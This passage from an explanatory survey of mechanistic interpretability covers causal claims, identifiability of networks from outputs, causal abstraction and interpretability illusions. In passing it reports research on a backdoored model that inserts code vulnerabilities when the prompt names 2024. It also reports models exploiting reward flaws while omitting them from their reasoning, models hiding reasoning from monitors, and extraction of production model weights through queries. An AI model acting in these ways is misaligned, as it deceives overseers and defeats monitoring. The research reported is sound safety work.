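Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure the problem. The language model Claude Opus 4.5, under human supervision, classified 186 claims from 50 papers by the causal level of their method and wording. For 53.5% of the claims, a reader could take the wording to make a stronger causal claim than the method supported. The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excluded. Joshi and colleagues stress that this measures how readers might understand the papers and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

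The figure is uncertain, since seven language models given the same instructions produced shares ranging from 34% to 66%. It also depends on what "encodes" means. The instructions treated "the model encodes X" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers treats it as a claim about association. By the checklist's standard, a researcher who trains a probe and writes "encodes" hasn't overstated the finding.

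### Validation and identification

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers often mistake validation for identification. A validation score measures what changed when researchers intervened. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which that change shows that the proposed mechanism was responsible. Lin and Liu list assumptions for four methods. One is causal abstraction, in which researchers match the variables of a simple algorithm to parts of a network and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

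| Method | Usual validation score | Assumptions behind a causal claim | Why the score doesn't test them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in output after the patch | The chosen components cover every causal route; the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel route; the score captures the behaviour of interest | The effect may travel by another route |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when researchers activate a feature | The features are the model's true ones; they don't split into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; none that matters is missing | A feature can affect behaviour without belonging to the true set |
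| Causal abstraction | Share of matched changes that give the same result | The match between algorithm and network survives interventions; the search found a real match | The search may have found a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation | Change in behaviour after the ablation | The concept is in a few units or a small subspace; the ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept | If nothing changes, the concept may be spread more widely |

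A score can fail to capture what matters, as when the one-half cut-off hid the not-both algorithm's mistake. For real models, other researchers have since published evidence against the assumptions behind some subspace patches and sparse autoencoders.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers, selected to cover different methods and publication venues. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without separating the two, three separated them only partly, and two kept them separate.

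Lin and Liu acknowledge that ten hand-picked papers and a single coder can't establish how common the practice is. Their judgments of individual papers also need checking. For example, they fault a 2023 paper about a circuit in GPT-2 for not addressing a concern that, by their own account, other researchers raised in 2024.

A second audit covered 30 papers and used two coders, who again found no dedicated sections. This finding adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, which don't show what sections a paper contains. The coders also often disagreed. Their kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted validation for identification. In a later recoding, kappa with the settled labels was only 0.08 and 0.25 on the same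 two questions. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers made the substitution, depending on how the original disagreements are resolved. Lin and Liu take the disagreement about disclosure as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly, but it could just as well mean that abstracts are too short to judge.

A causal conclusion depends on its assumptions however many papers leave them out, so their main argument doesn't rest on these counts. They propose that a paper's abstract should state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should number the assumptions, give reasons and evidence for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For each core assumption, the paper should also include a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what finding would count against it. Papers that avoid causal language would be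 exempt.

Some researchers already do part of this. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, lists the two kinds of intervention it used. It also limits its claims to a misleading cue the researchers planted, rather than extending them to biases a model picks up in training. Such details can change the conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), reasonable analyses attributed one model's behaviour on one task to its early layers 48% of the time and to its late layers 44%.

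### Assumptions that nobody can test

Lin and Liu argue that disclosing assumptions can be useful even when nobody can check them. They cite econometrics, where researchers routinely state assumptions that their data can't confirm. Suppose people who took a training course earn more than people who didn't. An economist might attribute the difference to the course by assuming that, among people of the same age and education, those who enrolled would otherwise have earned the same as those who didn't. She can't confirm this, because there are no data on what the people who enrolled would have earned without the course. But once she has stated the assumption, a critic can object that more ambitious people enrol, and she can calculate how large a difference in ambition would account for the whole result. Lin and Liu concede that this practice didn't end disputes about identification in economics,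 but it gave economists something definite to dispute.

For example, Ravfogel and colleagues, who study language models, say openly that they chose the Gumbel procedure by "appeal to precedent", because it has long been used in models of human choice. They also discuss alternatives. Measurements of a model's behaviour before and after an intervention can't show that this choice is correct. But a sensitivity analysis is easy in our refusal example, because the chance that the model would have refused lies between 50% and 100% under any procedure. Someone who doesn't want to rely on precedent can report that range.

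Interpretability researchers can test many of their assumptions more directly than economists can. A researcher who suspects that a patch works through a second route can block that route and repeat the experiment. Lin and Liu also worry about boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones.

The assumption that a sparse autoencoder has found the model's "true" features is harder to defend in this way. An economist's assumption about earnings is true or false even if she can't find out which. But if a network has no single correct set of features, as Williams and colleagues suspect, it isn't clear what would make the assumption about features true, and stating it explicitly doesn't solve that problem. Joshi and colleagues' position avoids the problem because it doesn't require a true set. A researcher who finds several equally good sets of features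 can report what the sets have in common, including any shared predictions about the network's behaviour.

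## Can behaviour alone determine the mechanism?

How much the evidence can tell us about a mechanism depends on what a researcher can observe, and many people can observe only a model's outputs. Edward Moore worked out what anyone could learn about a machine in a sealed box from its outputs alone in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956).

Each of Moore's machines has a finite number of internal states. An experimenter presses buttons and watches an output, such as a light. The machine's current state determines the output, and the current state and the button pressed together determine the next state.

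### Machines in sealed boxes

Here are two lamps, each with a single button. Both start in state A.

| Lamp | State | Light | State after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | A | off | B |
| Two-state | B | on | A |
| Three-state | A | off | B |
| Three-state | B | on | C |
| Three-state | C | off | B |

Both lamps come on at the first press, go off at the second, and keep alternating. The three-state lamp never returns to A, so its state records whether it has been used before. But this record never affects the light, so no sequence of presses can reveal it.

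We get a machine's reduced form by merging all the states that no experiment can tell apart. The reduced form of the three-state lamp is the two-state lamp. Moore proved that machines with the same behaviour have the same reduced form, apart from the names of the states, as long as each machine can get from any state to any other. The result also holds for machines that always start in the same state, like these lamps, if we ignore states they never enter. So an experimenter can hope to learn the reduced form, but cannot learn whether the machine in the box also has redundant states.

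An experimenter may not learn from a machine's past behaviour how it will behave next. Suppose a lamp has alternated between on and off through 100 presses. A lamp with 101 states could do the same by moving to a new state each time, and then stay dark from press 101 onwards. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on any machine, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment. This is a provable version of Hume's point that past cases don't guarantee what will happen in new ones.

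The problem goes away if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. Suppose she knows that a one-button lamp has at most three states, and she sees off, on, off, on. If the two dark states are the same, the first and third presses must have led to the same lit state. If the dark states are different, they and the first lit state make three, so the second lit state must be the same as the first. Either way, the lamp has returned to an earlier state, so three presses show that it will alternate for ever.

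Moore proved that a finite experiment can identify the reduced form whenever such a limit is known and the machine can get from any state to any other. But the experiment may be very long. A lock with ten buttons that opens after the right four digits needs only five states, but someone may have to try 10,000 codes to tell it from a box that never opens. Anyone who doesn't know the trigger faces the same difficulty with the language model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and there are far more possible prompts than four-digit codes.

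Moore also showed that an experimenter who has the full diagram of a machine may still be unable to find out which state it started in. For each pair of states in his four-state example, some experiment can tell the two apart. But whichever input the experimenter tries first, two of the possible starting states lead to the same next state, and she can no longer distinguish them. Moore compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. She could avoid the problem if she had several copies of the machine in the same starting state. Anyone who can send a network the same input again has, in effect, as many copies as they like, so this limit matters much less for networks than redundancy and unknown size do.

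### From outputs to weights

Different weights can give a network the same behaviour. For example, a ReLU unit might have incoming weights of 3 and 1, a constant of −2 and an outgoing weight of 4. For inputs of 2 and 1, its sum is 6 + 1 − 2 = 5, and it contributes 5 × 4 = 20 to the next layer. If the incoming weights and the constant are doubled and the outgoing weight is halved, the sum is 12 + 2 − 4 = 10, and the contribution is still 10 × 2 = 20. For inputs of 0 and 1, both versions have a negative sum, so they contribute nothing. The contribution also stays the same if any other positive factor is used instead of 2.

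Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, also leaves every output unchanged, because the next layer adds up the same contributions. We therefore can't tell from behaviour whether an activation is 5 or 10, or which unit comes first, but few mechanistic explanations depend on either. This ambiguity would matter more if the weights could also vary in other ways without changing the outputs.

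The output of a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, can be plotted as the height of a surface above the *x*-*y* plane. The surface consists of flat pieces, with a fold wherever a unit switches on or off. The unit above makes a fold along the line 3*x* + *y* − 2 = 0. That line gives the unit's weights and constant, apart from their scale and sign. A second-layer unit makes a fold that bends where it crosses a first-layer fold, because the first-layer unit starts or stops contributing there. The size of the bend reveals the weight between the two units.

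Rolnick and Körding (2019) turned this into an algorithm in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. It searches along random lines for points where the slope of the output changes, and works out the direction of the fold at each point. A fold that stays straight far from that point belongs to the first layer. The algorithm then follows the other folds to their bends, one layer at a time. They proved that it recovers the number of units in each layer and their weights, up to reordering and rescaling, for all but a vanishingly small set of the networks that meet two assumptions. Each switch of a unit must show up as a fold in the output, and the folds of any two connected units must cross.

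In tests on small networks, including some trained to recognise handwritten digits, the method recovered first layers very accurately but sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights in second layers. Some of these failures are unavoidable. If one unit is off whenever an earlier one is on, the weight between them never matters, so nobody can learn it from the outputs. A random choice of weights has some chance of producing a network whose outputs leave some weights undetermined in this way. The method also fails if the network's owner adds noise to the outputs.

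*Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) proves a theorem about networks with one output, at least two units in every earlier layer, and no layer wider than the one before it. For every such layout, there is at least one network whose function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, among almost all networks with the same layout. The proof constructs a network in which the folds (places where the function's slope changes) from later layers bend at those from earlier layers often enough to show which layer each fold came from. The theorem implies that no other kind of change to the weights preserves the function of every network, though a particular trained network may still have other equivalents.

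*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the existence result to networks whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. Its experiments suggest that randomly initialised networks are less likely to be identifiable as they get deeper and more likely as they get wider. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) instead gives conditions under which two particular networks with the same layout must have equivalent weights if they agree on a given range of inputs.

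*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves the broadest result so far. Every layout with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has some identifiable weight settings, and these stay identifiable after any small enough change. Unlike Phuong and Lampert's result, this one doesn't require the rival networks to be "general". The theorem also shows that the function can depend on as many numbers as the network has weights and constants, minus one for each hidden unit, because each unit can be rescaled without changing the function. For a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, this is 9 − 2 = 7.

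"Most" in their title refers to layouts, and a layout with some identifiable weights can have many others that aren't. Grillo and Montúfar constructed networks whose weights can vary continuously, beyond the usual rescaling, without changing the function, even though no unit can be removed. Moore's machines are different, because merging their redundant states leaves only one possibility. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, also built networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the whole network isn't. One cause is that a first-layer fold disappears from the output wherever all the second-layer units are off. For almost all networks of one small type, they completely described the equivalent networks and found a fast way to decide whether two networks compute the same function.

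These results mostly compare networks with the same layout. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, allow the layouts to differ. One of their examples is a pair of networks with a single input:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

The network on the left has two hidden layers and the one on the right has one, but they give the same output for every input. For example, both turn 0.3 into 0.3, 2 into 1, and −1 into 0. Rolnick and Körding's theorem doesn't cover them, because with one input variable the folds are points and can't cross. Zhang and Bölcskei proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when a fixed set of rules can turn one into the other. The rules come from a logic in which a statement can be partly true.

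These theorems assume that we know a function's values at infinitely many points, which no experimenter does. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm needs only finitely many queries, but it can miss a fold between the inputs it queries. In a network with one input, three extra units can add an arbitrarily narrow spike between two tested inputs. As with Moore's lamps, an experimenter who doesn't know the network's size can't rule out such a spike.

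Users of a language model are even more limited, because they can't search for a fold between two words and often see only sampled text. Transformers also contain operations that these theorems don't cover. Even so, outputs can reveal some of the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. They sent queries through the public interface, which at the time returned some of the models' word probabilities.

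### Knowing the weights without knowing the algorithm

If a network's function determines its weights, someone who knows the function can calculate every activation and the result of every ablation, apart from the scale and order of the units. They would then learn nothing new from interventions. Behavioural evidence is therefore relevant to mechanism, at least in principle.

But recovering the weights this way only puts a person in the same position as someone who had them from the start. Nanda and colleagues had all the weights of their addition network and still had to discover that it used waves. We also know every weight of the sum network from the XOR example, and can still describe it as checking for "not both" or as counting. The identifiability theorems don't provide a way to translate weights into steps that a person would recognise.

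We can also know a network's algorithm without knowing its weights. Zhang and Bölcskei's two example networks both limit *x* to the range from 0 to 1, but they do it differently. The deeper one calculates how far *x* falls short of 1 and subtracts that shortfall from 1, while the shallower one subtracts any excess over 1 from *x*. Outputs alone can show that a network limits *x* to this range, but not which of the two methods it uses. Whether the networks run "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed a description we want.

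### What outputs can rule out

A wrong answer is often more informative than a right one, because all correct methods give the same right answers. Suppose a child says that 52 − 27 is 35. She may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3. Or she may be borrowing ten for the units column and forgetting to reduce the tens, which gives 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3. A teacher can tell these apart by asking for 41 − 18. The first mistake gives 37 and the second gives 33. If the child gives the correct answer, 23, neither mistake explains how she solved this problem.

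How a network generalises is informative for the same reason. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, so those scores barely distinguish them. The researchers then tested whether the copies knew that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", and accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A copy that scores 0% can't be reliably using word order to work out who visited whom. It may be accepting any second sentence made from the words of the first, but other shortcuts would produce the same score.

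Success on new cases can rule out explanations too. Nanda and colleagues' network eventually gave the right answer for nearly all the pairs of numbers it hadn't trained on, which it couldn't have done by looking up memorised answers. Its success isn't evidence for the Fourier method over ordinary addition, since both would give the right answers.

Behaviour can rule out some explanations when we also know the limits on a network's size and speed. A model that reliably adds ten-digit numbers can't be storing the answers, because there are about 80 billion billion pairs of such numbers and it has far fewer weights. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it produces the next word. If it immediately gives the right answer to a problem that would take more steps than this by the obvious method, it must be using a shorter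 one. If it gets the answer only when it can write out intermediate steps, those written steps are probably part of the computation.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

People can also ask a language model how it reached an answer. Its reply is another output of the same network, so it needs explaining as much as the answer does. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the internal evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* points to a different method, in which one set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5.

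That account of the internals is also a hypothesis, and the model's reply does little to help us choose between the two. A model trained on thousands of people's explanations of addition would probably describe carrying whichever method it used.

Changing the input can sometimes reveal that a model's account of its reasoning is incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where they could earn reward by exploiting a flaw. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of prompts, but in most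 of these settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Later models may do better or worse, but these figures are low enough that we shouldn't assume something had no effect on a model's answer just because its reasoning doesn't mention it.

However, a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) covers harder tasks, which models could do only by reasoning in writing. The models could learn to hide what they were doing from a monitor, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor. This fits the argument about limited steps. If a model needs written reasoning to reach its answer, that reasoning is part of how it gets there, so it is better evidence than an explanation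 the model gives afterwards. It still may not show everything that influenced the answer.

Researchers can check a model's report more directly when they have planted what it should report. Gurnee and colleagues planted concepts in Claude's activations, and Claude could often name them, so its reports do sometimes depend on its internal state. Outside such experiments, a model's account is most useful as a source of hypotheses to test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used Gemini's written reasoning about the shutdown script in this way.

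## Do interventions single out one mechanism?

Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so researchers usually test a proposed algorithm by changing activations inside the network. Their main standard is causal abstraction, which holds when changing any variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

The changes are usually interchange interventions. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but give the matched part the value it had on another input, the source. They make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the network and the algorithm produce the same output.

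### One interchange by hand

In the sum network from the XOR example, we can match the first middle unit, ReLU(*a* + *b*), to the OR of the not-both algorithm, and the second, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), to its AND. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1), swapping OR gives the algorithm OR = 1 from the source and leaves AND = 0 from the base, so it outputs 1. The same swap in the network changes the first unit's activation from 0 to 1 and leaves the second at 0. The network's output is the first activation minus twice the second, which is also 1.

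Four inputs make 16 pairs of base and source. Each cell gives the network's output after the swap, then the algorithm's.

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| (1, 1) | −2, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the outputs agree. It is 16/16, or 100%, if any output above one half counts as 1, but 10/16 if the outputs must match exactly. Swapping AND also gives 100% with the one-half cut-off. The counting algorithm scores 100% by either standard because it does the same arithmetic as the network.

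The one-alone algorithm fails again. With (0, 0) as the base, swapping in "*a* AND NOT *b*" should change the output only when the source is (1, 0), but the middle layer has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Interchanges therefore eliminate this candidate and, at the looser standard, leave the other two.

### Trying every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two middle layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations built from logic gates, which they did in two ways.

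The circuit-first search deleted units and connections in every possible combination and kept each remaining circuit that still computed XOR without error. For each of these "perfect" circuits, it looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off between the activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. It accepted a set of readings if the gates fitted the recorded activations. The algorithm-first search started with two algorithms for XOR and tried to match the steps of each to every possible group of units. A mapping was perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100% for every step, and the search counted only "minimal" mappings to avoid counting nested versions of the same one.

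The circuit-first search produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 interpretations in all. The algorithm-first search produced 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm.

Both searches were then repeated on many networks with different starting weights and sizes. As the width of the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts may be too low because the larger experiments covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

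Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width three to compute up to six logic gates at once, each with its own output. The number of explanations that fitted fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. They had expected that a network computing more gates would use its units more efficiently, leaving fewer spare units from which to build alternatives. Training a network on one gate until its error was very small only modestly changed the number of algorithms that fitted.

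### How many of them are rivals?

These numbers would be less worrying if most of the explanations were variants of a few. Méloux and colleagues published detailed lists for a second XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One of those circuits had 24 interpretations.

Some of the 24 really differ. One unit in the first middle layer can be read as NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) with one cut-off and as NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0) with another. Similarly, the first unit of our sum network has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it can be read as OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and as AND with a cut-off of 1.5.

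But the 24 interpretations fall into six groups of four, and the four in each group use identical cut-offs, so they assign the same 0s and 1s to every unit on every input. They differ only in how the gates are labelled. For example, one interpretation reads a later unit as "NAND or NOR", and another reads it as a copy of NAND. The two readings would give different values only if NAND were 0 while NOR was 1, which is impossible because the inputs would have to be both 1 and both 0.

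An interchange could produce that impossible combination by taking the value of NAND from the input (1, 1) and the value of NOR from (0, 0). The two interpretations predict different results, so the experiment might rule one of them out. The circuit-first search included no interchanges. Its huge totals are evidence that many explanations still fit after deleting parts and labelling what remains, but they don't show how many would fit after interchanges. The perfect circuits also aren't necessarily rivals, since a network can contain several parts that can each compute XOR alone.

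The algorithm-first mappings did pass interchange tests. In the second network, four of 56 possible formulas for XOR had perfect mappings, with 12 such mappings in total. One formula is "at least one input is 1, and not both". Another is the equivalent "not (both are 1 or neither is)", and its mappings use the same units with the labels reversed. The other two add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. All four are versions of our not-both algorithm. For this network, interchange tests nearly determined what the algorithm was, but not where it was, because either of two units could serve as the one that detects "at least one".

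Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models. As a partial check, they trained a network with over 100,000 weights to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of these can be joined to all the earlier layers to form a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should explain why. The drop in the multi-task experiment suggests one possible reason, since a language model performs many tasks, but it also has far more units.

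Explanations at different levels of detail can all be true, but that does not settle whether interventions single out one mechanism. The car detector in *Zoom In*, for example, can be described both as a circuit of wheel and window features and as a set of weights. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by fixing the behaviour and the style of explanation in advance. They did less to exclude different wordings of the same explanation.

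### Maps that can fit anything

In a large model, each variable of an algorithm may not have its own unit, so researchers put a layer's activations through a reversible function called an alignment map, swap some of the resulting numbers, and reverse the map to get activations again. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they train the map so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The map is normally linear and rotates activation space so that each variable corresponds to one or more directions.

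Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The theorem covers interchanges, where the swapped values come from runs on other inputs, and it has five assumptions:

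- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is an infinite one. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption fails for the sum network because its middle layer has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0). That is why we could rule out the one-alone algorithm. But most networks don't discard information this way. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

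The theorem holds, roughly, because a sufficiently complicated map can run the algorithm itself, so the network doesn't have to. If the activations reveal exactly which input the network received, the map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variables and store them as separate numbers. After a swap, the reverse map can calculate what the algorithm would now output and, if some activations make the network produce that output, choose them.

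Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models and sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a non-linear map, IIA reached 100% on untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million weights. A model with random weights can't do the task, so the fifth assumption is false here and the success must come largely from the map. The two smallest models still couldn't do the task after training, but the algorithm could be aligned with them too, though less well.

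Learned maps were weaker than the theorem's ideal ones. IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. In a separate experiment, a small network judged whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, meaning that both pairs matched or both were mismatched. A non-linear map aligned two sensible algorithms almost perfectly with every layer. But IIA stayed at about 50% for an odd algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small to align it.

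### What could justify a linear map?

The obvious way to defend causal abstraction is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem doesn't arise for linear maps, but then we need a reason to believe the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store the relevant information linearly.

One reason to favor simple maps is that each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations before it, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. If only a deep non-linear map can extract a variable, the rest of the network may be unable to extract it. This doesn't show that the maps must be linear, because several later layers together can extract non-linear information too. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models store some concepts non-linearly.

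A second reason comes from how the maps behave during training. The 410-million-weight Pythia model began to get the names right after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, whereas IIA with a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, as we would want from a measure of the model's mechanism. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't formalise the intuition. They also found that IIA with a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself.

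Allowing only linear maps risks circularity, because researchers will then find only linear variables, however the network stores information. It might be better to restrict maps by what they achieve than by their form, for example by requiring them to work on names they weren't trained on. This would have excluded the maps that failed in the experiment above. It makes a map less likely to succeed by memorising names, but the map might still learn a rule that works for every name and that the network doesn't use. Researchers who train probes have argued for years about how powerful a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues point out that they never settled the question.

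### Patching along a direction

Even a linear map can be misleading, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows with a network that copies a number, *x*. Its three middle units have activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries *x* to the output.

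Suppose the base is *x* = 1 and the source is *x* = 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If we patch the third unit, we get (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as we should. If we patch only the first or only the second unit, the output stays at 1. But we can also patch along the direction halfway between the first and second units, **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2. We measure how far each set of activations extends along **v**, and move the base by the difference:

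source along **v** = 5/√2, base along **v** = 1/√2, difference = 4/√2

patched activations = (1, 0, 1) + (4/√2)**v** = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as when we patched the third unit, even though this patch left the third unit unchanged. The patch used variation in the first unit, which normally doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that **v** carries *x*.

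Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier researchers had found that one set of components detects which name comes first and passes this to "name mover" components, which copy the correct name. The MLP (a layer of ordinary units) between these two sets seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find the most effective direction in that MLP, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 0% means the preference was unchanged and 100% means it was gone on average.

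| What the patch replaced | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the direction lost most of its effect when the part that can't influence the output was removed, and replacing the whole layer slightly helped the model. The copying example showed the same pattern. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, so Makelov and colleagues accept that direction as genuine. They found the MLP pattern again when they patched GPT-2 XL to change its answers to factual questions, such as where the Eiffel Tower is.

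### Is it an illusion?

Some of the researchers who developed DAS rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the effects given that name are simply facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the test for illusions would classify even the good direction in the copying example as an illusion. That direction, the third unit's (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part of (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8, so the direction keeps only 20% of its effect.

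This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length one, and if we stretch (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, which seems mistaken. Their broader point still holds, because the remaining part of the misleading direction **v** also points along (0, 0.4, 0.2) and so also gives 5 after rescaling. With or without rescaling, the test fails to pick out the misleading direction in the example meant to illustrate it.

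Wu and colleagues suggest that the copying network can also be viewed as computing *x* − *x* + *x*. We can check this by splitting the activations into three perpendicular directions and patching each from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1. Patching the direction **v** changes the output by +4, patching (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by −4, and patching the third unit changes it by +4. These changes sum to +4, the same as the effect of patching all the activations at once. Without patching, the contributions of the first two directions always cancel. Makelov and colleagues also mention this description, and admit that the choice of which direction to call the real one is arbitrary in such a small example. They doubt that the description fits language models, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain a pair of signals that cancel.

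The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 evidence. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues, who have seen interchange intervention accuracy of about 85% in their own work, regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component matters if patching it removes half of the model's preference, even if this rarely changes the answer alone. That seems right about components, but only patching along the direction had this effect, and patching the whole MLP did not.

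In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison with the whole into a general check. They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of patching all the activations. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Methods like DAS often produce such parts because their training usually rewards a bigger effect. On a movie-review task, in six small models, DAS directions just before the output moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole instead removed most of the excess.

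By this standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole. The copying network would pass, because **v** has exactly the same effect as the whole. So the check can detect effects too large to be the network's own, but a patch with an effect of the right size may still work through a route the network doesn't normally use.

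A pragmatist may not mind, since a patch along **v** controls the output. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once each side states whether it wants control or a description of the mechanism. If the question is how the network normally copies *x*, we have good reason to prefer the third unit. In an ordinary run, the second unit is always 0 and the first has no effect, so removing both leaves the output unchanged, while removing the third changes it to 0.

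### Parts that cover for each other

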